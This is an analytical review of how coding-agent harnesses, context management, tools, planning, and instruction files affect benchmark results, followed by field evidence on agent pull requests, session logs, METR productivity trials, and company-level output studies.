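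An older version of the index, 1.4, isolated the effect of the harness by running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent and OpenCode, according to Artificial Analysis' *编程智能体基准测试*. Secondary reports put Opus 4.7's score on the index's first version at 61 in Cursor (Java Tech Enthusiast, *Which AI Coding Agent Reigns Supreme in 2026?*) and 60 in Claude Code (besthub.dev, *2026 AI Coding Agent Benchmark*). By contrast, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code raised its score from 49 to 60. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.7 several times, so these figures don't settle how the current products compare.

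On Artificial Analysis' website, *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI* shows Claude Code ahead by 68 to 47 on version 1.4. But Claude Code uses Opus 5 at a very high effort setting, while Cursor uses GPT-5.5, an older model from another company, at medium effort. The 21-point gap therefore combines the effects of the harness, the model and the effort setting.

Such gaps can be unstable, as two Artificial Analysis comparisons between Cursor and OpenCode show. OpenCode leads by 65 to 62 in *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode* and by 60 to 47 in the newer *Cursor CLIとOpencode*. Cursor was running GPT-5.5 at medium effort both times. Its index fell by 15 points because its score on the questions about code dropped from 75% to 28% between versions of the index, while its other two scores stayed the same or rose slightly. OpenCode had switched from Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two comparisons give no evidence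 that either harness got better or worse.

### Reporting the harness with the model

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score should come with a Harness Card, a form that describes the harness under seven headings:

| Heading | Examples of what evaluators would disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Container, limits on steps and time |
| Tools | List of tools, format of error messages |
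| Context | Window size, compaction, memory |
| Scheduling | Structure of the loop, rules for retrying |
| Observability | Logs and records kept |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work |
| Governance | Permissions, points where a person must approve |

To compare models, evaluators would either run them all in one named harness or run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report the effects of both model and harness. A single shared harness is cheaper, but it favours models that happen to suit it. msukhareva, a commentator on AI, describes a comparison that used neither design. Kimi K3's scores came from its maker's own harness, while each rival was given its best score from any harness. When Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 in a different harness, the model scored 3.3 points lower on the same benchmark.

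Disclosure is useful even if the harness matters less than the model and most harness effects are small, because readers need to know about the exceptions, such as a GPT model running in Claude Code. The card would also have helped with Vats and Golev's token counts if it had specified what each harness counts as a token used. But Zhang and colleagues' smallest design requires only one run of each of four pairings, which isn't enough to distinguish an unusual match between a model and a harness from a lucky run. It would also be worth recording how many attempts delivered work the grader could use.

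A leaderboard that mixes models and harnesses can still answer some questions, provided that one evaluator ran all the entries on the same version of the tasks:

| How two entries differ | What their scores compare |
|---|---|
| Only in the harness | The harnesses, with that model |
| Only in the model | The models, in that harness |
| Only in the effort setting | The settings, for that configuration |
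| In the harness and the model | The two complete configurations |

The last comparison is often the one a buyer needs. A team choosing between Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Astra doesn't have to know whether the model or the harness accounts for the difference in results. But a team that already pays for one model and is deciding whether to change harnesses needs two entries that use that model with different harnesses, and most leaderboards have few such pairs.

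## Changing one part of a harness

Whole-harness comparisons can't show which part caused a difference, because two products differ in their tools, prompts, limits and handling of old text all at once. Other experiments change one part, or a small group of parts, and keep the model and the rest of the harness fixed. Most of the effects depend heavily on the model and the size of its context window. For example, shortening old tool output let one model solve two thirds more tasks with a very small window but made no difference with a large one.

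### Shortening old tool output

Much of an agent's history consists of file contents, search results and test logs. Shortening the older ones makes room for more work, but it can remove a detail that the agent needs later.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, in two versions of a harness called Yuj. One version sends the whole conversation with every call and stops when the context window is full, much as mini-SWE-agent does. The other starts shortening older tool results when the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, and the permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles. In one attempt at a Django task, this cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters.

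Both versions attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, once each, with eight minutes per task.

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening | Solved only with full history | Solved only with shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

In the smallest window, many attempts with the full history ran out of room while the agent was still reading code. That window is tiny by commercial standards, since Claude Code's fixed text alone took up 16,600 tokens in Liu and Han's study. Shortening the history let the agent keep working, but didn't make it more efficient, and the total number of model calls doubled. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of attempts reached the limit, so shortening had few such failures to prevent. It could still cut the text per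 call by about 7% or hide something useful, but neither changed the number of solved tasks much.

Even with its history shortened, the agent solved 30 fewer tasks in the smallest window than in the largest window with its full history. Shortening therefore recovered about half of the tasks lost to the small window. This estimate is rough because Lewis tested the three windows at different times.

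The version with shortening also warned the model when it repeated a failing command or read for a long time without editing anything, and it corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands. Lewis didn't test these features separately. But they should help in a large window too, and the advantage on these tasks disappeared there, so the shortening probably caused most of the advantage.

Three other open-weight models also solved more of the 169 tasks in the smallest window, rising from 22 to 53, from 32 to 54 and from 16 to 25. The last gain could be due to chance. On 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that require a lot of reading, Qwen3.6 went from solving 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window, but from 101 to 99 in the largest. A third benchmark, FeatureBench, is a partial exception because the average share of target tests passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7% even in the largest window. However, each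 version completed only five tasks, and the comparison paired an earlier build of one version with a later build of the other.

### Stubs, summaries and retrieval

Most commercial agents keep working when the context window fills, so they already have some of the benefit that Lewis measured. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to do this. The first replaces old tool output with a short stub. The second does the same but lets the model retrieve the original. The third summarises the older part of the conversation. The fourth uses stubs first and summarises only if the history is still too long.

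They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three models from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters), all open-weight, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. With a context window of 32,000 tokens, 79% of SWE-bench attempts overflowed if the harness did nothing to prevent it, and the four methods raised the pass rate by an average of 35.7 points. The gain shrank to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. This matches the pattern Lewis found with different models and a different harness.

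A small context window can also reverse the ranking of models. With 32,000 tokens and no context management, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks and the smallest solved 9.4%. With summaries, the largest solved 58.4% and the smallest 23.8%. The largest model's attempts tend to be much longer, so it loses more when the harness cuts them off.

All four methods led to similar pass rates. Letting models retrieve old output had no measurable benefit over plain stubs. It scored higher in 15 comparisons, lower in 14, and the same in three. Models almost never used this option, perhaps because they could reopen the file or rerun the command.

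Costs differed more. With the smallest context window, the largest Nemotron model cost $2.57 per SWE-bench task with stubs alone and $1.25 with summaries. The combined method was cheapest on average. However, Fan and colleagues list prices without a discount for cached input. Rewriting old text changes the middle of the prompt, so the provider must reprocess everything after the change. With a large cache discount, a method that sends fewer tokens could save less money than these figures suggest, or none.

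### A shell or a full set of tools

Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files help a model that uses shell commands poorly, and they let the harness check each edit. But the tool descriptions take up space in every prompt, and a job that one shell command could do may need many tool calls.

Fan and colleagues compared a set of eight such tools, including a shell, with the shell alone. They kept everything else the same, including the 128,000-token context window and the combined method for managing it.

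| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The largest Nemotron model did better with only a shell, and its cost fell by 53% on SWE-bench and 30% on Terminal-Bench. It wrote larger pieces of code at once. Its biggest edit in a typical SWE-bench task grew from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it went back to change a file it had already edited fell from 4.6 per task to 1.5. Doing the same work in fewer calls meant resending much less text.

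The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its shell-only attempts on Terminal-Bench. Some of those attempts might have succeeded if the harness had returned an error and let the model try again, so the low score partly reflects how this harness handles unknown calls.

Mistral's results show that a model's general ability doesn't determine how well it works with only a shell. With all the tools, it was the best of the four models on SWE-bench, but with the shell alone it lost 23 points, and about a third of its attempts ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, it completed only six more tasks with the shell alone than with all the tools. Even when it had all the tools, it used the shell for 72% of its actions there, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

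Removing the tools also removed two safeguards: a rule that the model must read a file before changing it and an automatic check for errors after each Python edit. Losing these safeguards could explain some of Mistral's loss. Claude Opus 5 had no such loss when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, so a shell is enough for at least some strong models.

### Keeping a written plan

A written plan can stop an agent from forgetting part of a request or quitting early. But updating the plan uses tokens, and a bad plan can mislead the agent. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model writes a plan first and can revise it later. The harness adds the current version to every call.

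For the smallest Nemotron model, the plan raised the pass rate on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2% and the cost per task from $0.02 to $0.09. Without a plan, this model typically stopped after five turns, and 69% of its attempts ended without an edit. The plan reduced that share to 28%.

The two strongest models hardly needed help to keep going. Their pass rates were 2.0 and 0.4 points lower with the plan, which is well within chance for single runs. Their costs fell by about 30%, mostly because they checked finished edits less often. These results come from one design of planning tool, and an agent that already keeps a to-do list might not gain anything from a second one.

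### Dividing the work between agents

A harness can also give planning, coding and testing to separate agents. Each agent then has a simpler job and a shorter history, but a mistake by one becomes the starting point for the next. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three such arrangements, all built on the same basic harness, SWE-agent, so that tools and other engineering details wouldn't affect the results. The agents were tested on E2EDevBench, where they build 50 Python packages from written requirements. A language model judged which requirements each program met, with the help of tests adapted from the original projects.

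| Arrangement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 43.0% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| A developer, then a tester | 53.5% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| A designer, then a developer, then a tester | 32.8% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

A developer and a tester worked better than one agent with Pro, but with Flash the single agent was 3 points ahead. The pair's higher average therefore comes entirely from Pro. Zeng and colleagues think the single agent got absorbed in fixing small errors, because it wrote its first test around step 12, compared with step 28 for the pair. The pair may also have done better with Pro because the tester reads the requirements afresh and can notice what the developer missed.

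Adding a designer lowered the score by more than 20 points with both models. According to Zeng and colleagues, the developer treated the design document as authoritative and copied its mistakes, even though it also had the original requirements. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by correcting the designs by hand. If it's correct, it would help explain why planning did much less harm in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the model that wrote the plan could change it while working.

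Newer models may behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, gained little on *NL2Repo-Bench* from being able to delegate work.

Zeng and colleagues name omitted requirements and inadequate self-checking as the main obstacles. Their analysis of 1,000 unmet requirements supports omissions more strongly than inadequate self-checking. The agent overlooked 28% of these requirements and misunderstood or oversimplified another 22%. A further 21% failed because they depended on another feature that didn't work. Inadequate testing was the main cause of only 6% of the failures. These percentages include failures from the arrangement with a designer, which probably increased the number of planning errors.

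Classifying failures by where they began understates the importance of checking, however, because a good final check could also catch an overlooked requirement. The agents' own tests were too easy. The agents' programs passed 93% of them, but only 60% of the tests adapted from the original projects.

### Instruction files

Developers can supply some of the missing guidance in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The file can save the agent a search or give it a rule it couldn't guess, but it can also create work unrelated to the task.

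*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. The files ranged from 24 to about 2,000 words and averaged 641, weighted by the number of tasks from each project. Eight of the 12 had an overview of the codebase, and four of those described its folders one by one. Similarly, most of the `CLAUDE.md` files that Santos and colleagues collected described the project's architecture. The files can also tell agents which tools to use, such as the Python package manager `uv`.

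Four configurations attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent had generated using its harness's recommended command. The configurations were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex CLI with each of two GPT models, and Qwen Code (Alibaba's command-line agent) with a small Qwen model. They also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without generated files.

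| File and tasks | Change in pass rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, 12 newer projects | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, 12 newer projects | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in pass rate is distinguishable from zero, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Claude Code was the only harness in which the developers' files didn't raise the score.

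The agents did act on what the files said. They used `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But the overviews didn't help them reach the files they had to change any sooner. A capable agent can search a repository to find what it needs, so a description of the folders adds little.

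*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most failures came from mistakes in designing or connecting a feature rather than from a lack of facts about the repository. With only 17 tasks, the experiment rules out effects above 10 to 15 points but not smaller ones.

Both studies graded with tests, which rarely check whether code follows a team's conventions. Teams write these files partly to make agents follow those conventions. Since agents do follow the files, the benefit could appear in a maintainer's review even if the pass rate stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and listing only what the agent can't learn from the project's documentation. Repeating the comparison with FrontierCode's rubrics would show whether such files make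 patches easier to merge.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Users rarely choose harness changes one by one. The changes come in frequent updates, which can install automatically. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted about 12 releases a week for Codex CLI and 10 for Gemini CLI. To measure how updates affect an agent's results, they ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code twice each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, throughout.

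The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (p = 0.23). The best releases, at 39%, were among the earliest. Average token use grew by 71%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe this as nearly doubling. The prompt at the start of a task grew by 8%, and the newer releases took 18% more turns.

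Some of the increases came suddenly. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens for the same pass rate of 26%. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works, not how a model behaves when using it.

The ups and downs in the pass rate, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat as effects of the updates, are harder to interpret because the two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, the pass rates of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points by chance. The actual range was 16 points, so some releases may really have been better than others, but most of the differences between neighbouring releases could be chance.

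Despite the flat trend, some updates improved the agent in ways that SWE-bench doesn't measure. One of the largest added support for more languages, and another made it easier for other programs to use the agent. The test also used the same model throughout, while the developers may have been adapting the harness to newer ones. Its limit of ten minutes per task could have penalised releases that worked longer. The result still agrees with what Liu and Han found when they tested a year-old release of Claude Code.

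### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the product "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the reports to three changes in its own software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

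| In effect | Change | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less capable |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| 16 to 20 April | System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | Less wordy output | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

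Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, stressed that the models did not cause the problems. The deletion bug shows how a fault in the harness can make a model seem weaker. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the provider from reusing cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

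Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. A benchmark would be very unlikely to reveal the deletion bug, because a benchmark attempt runs without an hour's break. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The length limits had passed several weeks of testing before release. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. A drop of that size is easy to miss. Detecting a 3-point difference on 500 tasks would take about four runs of each version by Bjarnason and colleagues' method.

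Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and it releases changes more gradually when they might lower quality. It has also asked more staff to use the same version as customers, which could reveal faults that appear only after a session has been open for hours.

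## Evidence from real projects and working developers

Field evidence comes from people using coding agents for work they need done, like the users who noticed Claude Code's problems before Anthropic's evaluations revealed them. Their requests are as vague or detailed as requests usually are in everyday work, and someone has to maintain the code afterwards.

Researchers who study agents on real projects lose control over the tasks. Developers decide which jobs to give an agent, which product to use and when to give up, so a high success rate may come from a good agent or from easy jobs and lenient reviewers. Randomised trials restore some of that control, but they take months, and newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear.

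### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Pull requests are a public record of what an agent proposed and what the project did with it. *AIDev* (2026) describes the largest collection, with 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a subset of about 33,600 from repositories with at least 100 stars. Agents opened the pull requests in this subset between December 2024 and July 2025, so the models behind them are well over a year old.

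For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh gathered newer records, up to November 2025, for 489 popular Python projects and counted how many closed pull requests the projects had merged.

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% |
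| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% |

The merge rate for human pull requests was about 85%. The products had different users and did different work, so the merge rates don't show that Codex beats human developers or that Devin fails most of the time. In the first release of the AIDev data, from July 2025, Codex had opened 90% of the pull requests. Based on the counts in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), only 0.7% of Codex's pull requests went to projects with more than 500 stars, compared with 11% of Devin's.

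The agents also open pull requests under different accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them, while Devin and Copilot have their own. A developer who has permission to merge can accept a change from Codex immediately, without anyone else reviewing it.

Developers also used the agents for different tasks. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Copilot has more bug fixes than new features (1,993 compared with 1,661), while Codex has more than twice as many new features as bug fixes (10,019 compared with 4,338).

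An invented example shows how much this can distort a merge rate. Agents A and B each open 100 pull requests in two projects, one lenient and one strict.

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 8 of 20 merged (40%) | 80% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 merged (95%) | 40 of 80 merged (50%) | 59% |

Agent B does better in both projects, but its overall rate is 21 points lower because most of its work went to the strict project. Something similar may have happened in the Python data. When Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the pull requests, Claude Code's were more likely to be merged than Codex's, though the difference wasn't significant.

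The order also changes with the type of work. Among the security-related pull requests in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex is still first with 86.6%, but Cursor is second with 76.5% and Claude Code third with 58.6%. Claude Code had fewer than 70 of these pull requests, so its figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

A fairer comparison keeps the developer and the project the same. Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code, and according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than the same developers' own pull requests. This is better evidence of a real gap than any of the pooled rates, though the developers still chose which tasks to give the agent.

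### Merge times and reasons for rejection

Many agent pull requests were merged with very little scrutiny. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests took six minutes or less to merge. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Merges within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, were about three times as common for agents as for humans.

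Russo also estimated how much the waiting time depends on the project. For example, if one project closes three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another closes three after 20, 40 and 80 hours, about 90% of the variation on a logarithmic scale is between the two projects. In the real data, the figure for agents' pull requests was 39%, even after adjusting for the agent, the change and the visible features of the project. The speed at which projects dealt with pull requests also varied more between projects for agents' pull requests than for human ones. An average merge time for Claude Code or Codex therefore partly reflects which projects received its pull requests.

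A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. When Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected pull requests by hand, the main reasons were that reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. The Python projects rejected 23% of agents' pull requests. If the same share applied there, clear agent failures would make up only about 8% of all closed pull requests. This is a rough estimate, because many rejections come without an explanation. An inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests, cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), found no visible reason for a third of the rejections.

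A merge is weak evidence of quality, since 61.4% of agents' pull requests in a study by Duma and colleagues had no record of a human review. Bugs found later are a better measure. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce a bug. But the agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined jobs, so this doesn't show that they would do as well on other work.

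### What developers keep from a session

A pull request shows only what a developer decided to submit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers the work leading up to that, using logs of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session and works out which committed lines came from the agent and which from the human. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

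Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, the agents overwrote 8.1%, and developers rewrote the remaining 3% or so. The uncommitted code was not necessarily wrong, since a developer may ask for a quick experiment or have the agent try two designs and discard one.

The code developers kept wasn't necessarily good either. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. They may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less.

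The security results fit the second explanation somewhat better. A scanning tool found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 when the human and the agent both wrote code, and 0.12 when the human wrote all of it. But such tools also flag some harmless code, and people may vibe code different kinds of programs than they write by hand.

Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Yet a language model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success.

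These figures are compatible because developers usually keep going until the result is acceptable. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of satisfying the developer, an agent would score 50% on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but would finish 87.5% of jobs within three attempts (1 − 0.5³). The exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how an agent that often gets things wrong can still finish most jobs when somebody keeps correcting it.

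Much of the work in these sessions wouldn't appear in a coding benchmark. Questions about existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, and requests for new code only 12.1%. *SWE-Together* draws its recorded sessions from this collection.

The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. Sessions that people gave up on early may also be missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had failed completely without leaving a record, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

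### METR's trial with experienced developers

Merge rates and session records don't show whether the developer would have finished sooner without the agent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested this directly in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

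The developers recorded how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The effect is

change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but after finishing, the developers still believed it had shortened the tasks by 20%. The trial is a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time they save, even though the tools it tested are long out of date.

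The developers listed their tasks before a coin toss decided which ones they could use AI for, so they couldn't inflate the result by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. They could still leave tasks off the list. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

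### The second trial and its missing tasks

This problem became much worse in a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
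| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

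Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, AI reduces the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 12.5, a saving of only 11%.

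METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while the agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, tries to correct for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment. The correction raised the overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, so the 20% is closer to a generous guess than a measurement.

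METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Using a fixed task removes the selection of tasks, but the pilot covers only one task, from AI research. It also measures only the difference between the two models, so it can't replace a comparison with no AI.

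### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code with no spending limits. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

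AI caused only part of that increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 (1.5 times as many) while the others go from 20 to 24 (1.2 times as many), the estimate is that AI multiplied the adopter's output by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

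That estimate is uncertain. In the simplest model, adoption raised output by 42% on average. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet gave averages of about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, which is plausible because much of the increase came months after developers started.

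The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than features, but it's unclear from the data whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

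The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That is reassuring, but the measure doesn't cover production failures or code that is hard to maintain. Another large dataset, covering 22,000 developers and collected by the analytics company Faros AI, looks worse. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

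### From more code to more software

Pull requests are an intermediate step towards released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases, which are packaged versions for others to use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-adopters" may be using AI privately. With autocomplete and both kinds of agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone), commits rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

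Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside 718 companies, using records up to March 2026.

| Study | Code written | Work finished |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, all AI tools together | Commits +180% | Releases +30% |
| Chen and Stratton, coding agents | Lines +30%, pull requests +23% | No significant change in completed issues |

The second study finds much smaller effects on code, partly because it counts every engineer at a company that adopted agents, including those who didn't use them. It rules out a rise of more than 12% in completed issues (the items on a team's task list), and the issues don't seem to have become larger.

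Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss between commits and releases to human work that AI doesn't speed up as much. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (chosen here for simplicity), a stage produces

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

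where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. With the same human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, and after a second stage of the same kind, by 10%. Releases rose by more than this, which could be because agents also help with the later stages, as Demirer and colleagues suggest, or because the real weights differ.

Demirer and colleagues found a clear rise in new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

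None of these outcomes is a pass rate, because developers aren't working from a fixed set of tasks and a count of pull requests or releases leaves out failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time could still double a developer's output if each attempt takes a few minutes of their time. The number of releases also depends on when a team decides to publish, and one release may contain a small fix or six months of work.

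### Why field results and benchmarks disagree

Opus 5 passes 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, but companies using agents have shown no clear rise in completed work. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

The simplest explanation is that most field data come from older models. Nobody has repeated METR's first trial with a model comparable to Fable 5, and METR's pilot suggests that newer models help considerably more on at least one task. But Chen and Stratton's records run to March 2026, when agents were already far better than in early 2025, so the models' age probably doesn't explain everything.

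The kind of codebase also seems to matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% increase wasn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two groups was significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit the models better regardless of the code's age. METR's first trial used large, mature projects that their developers knew extremely well, so the agent could help less.

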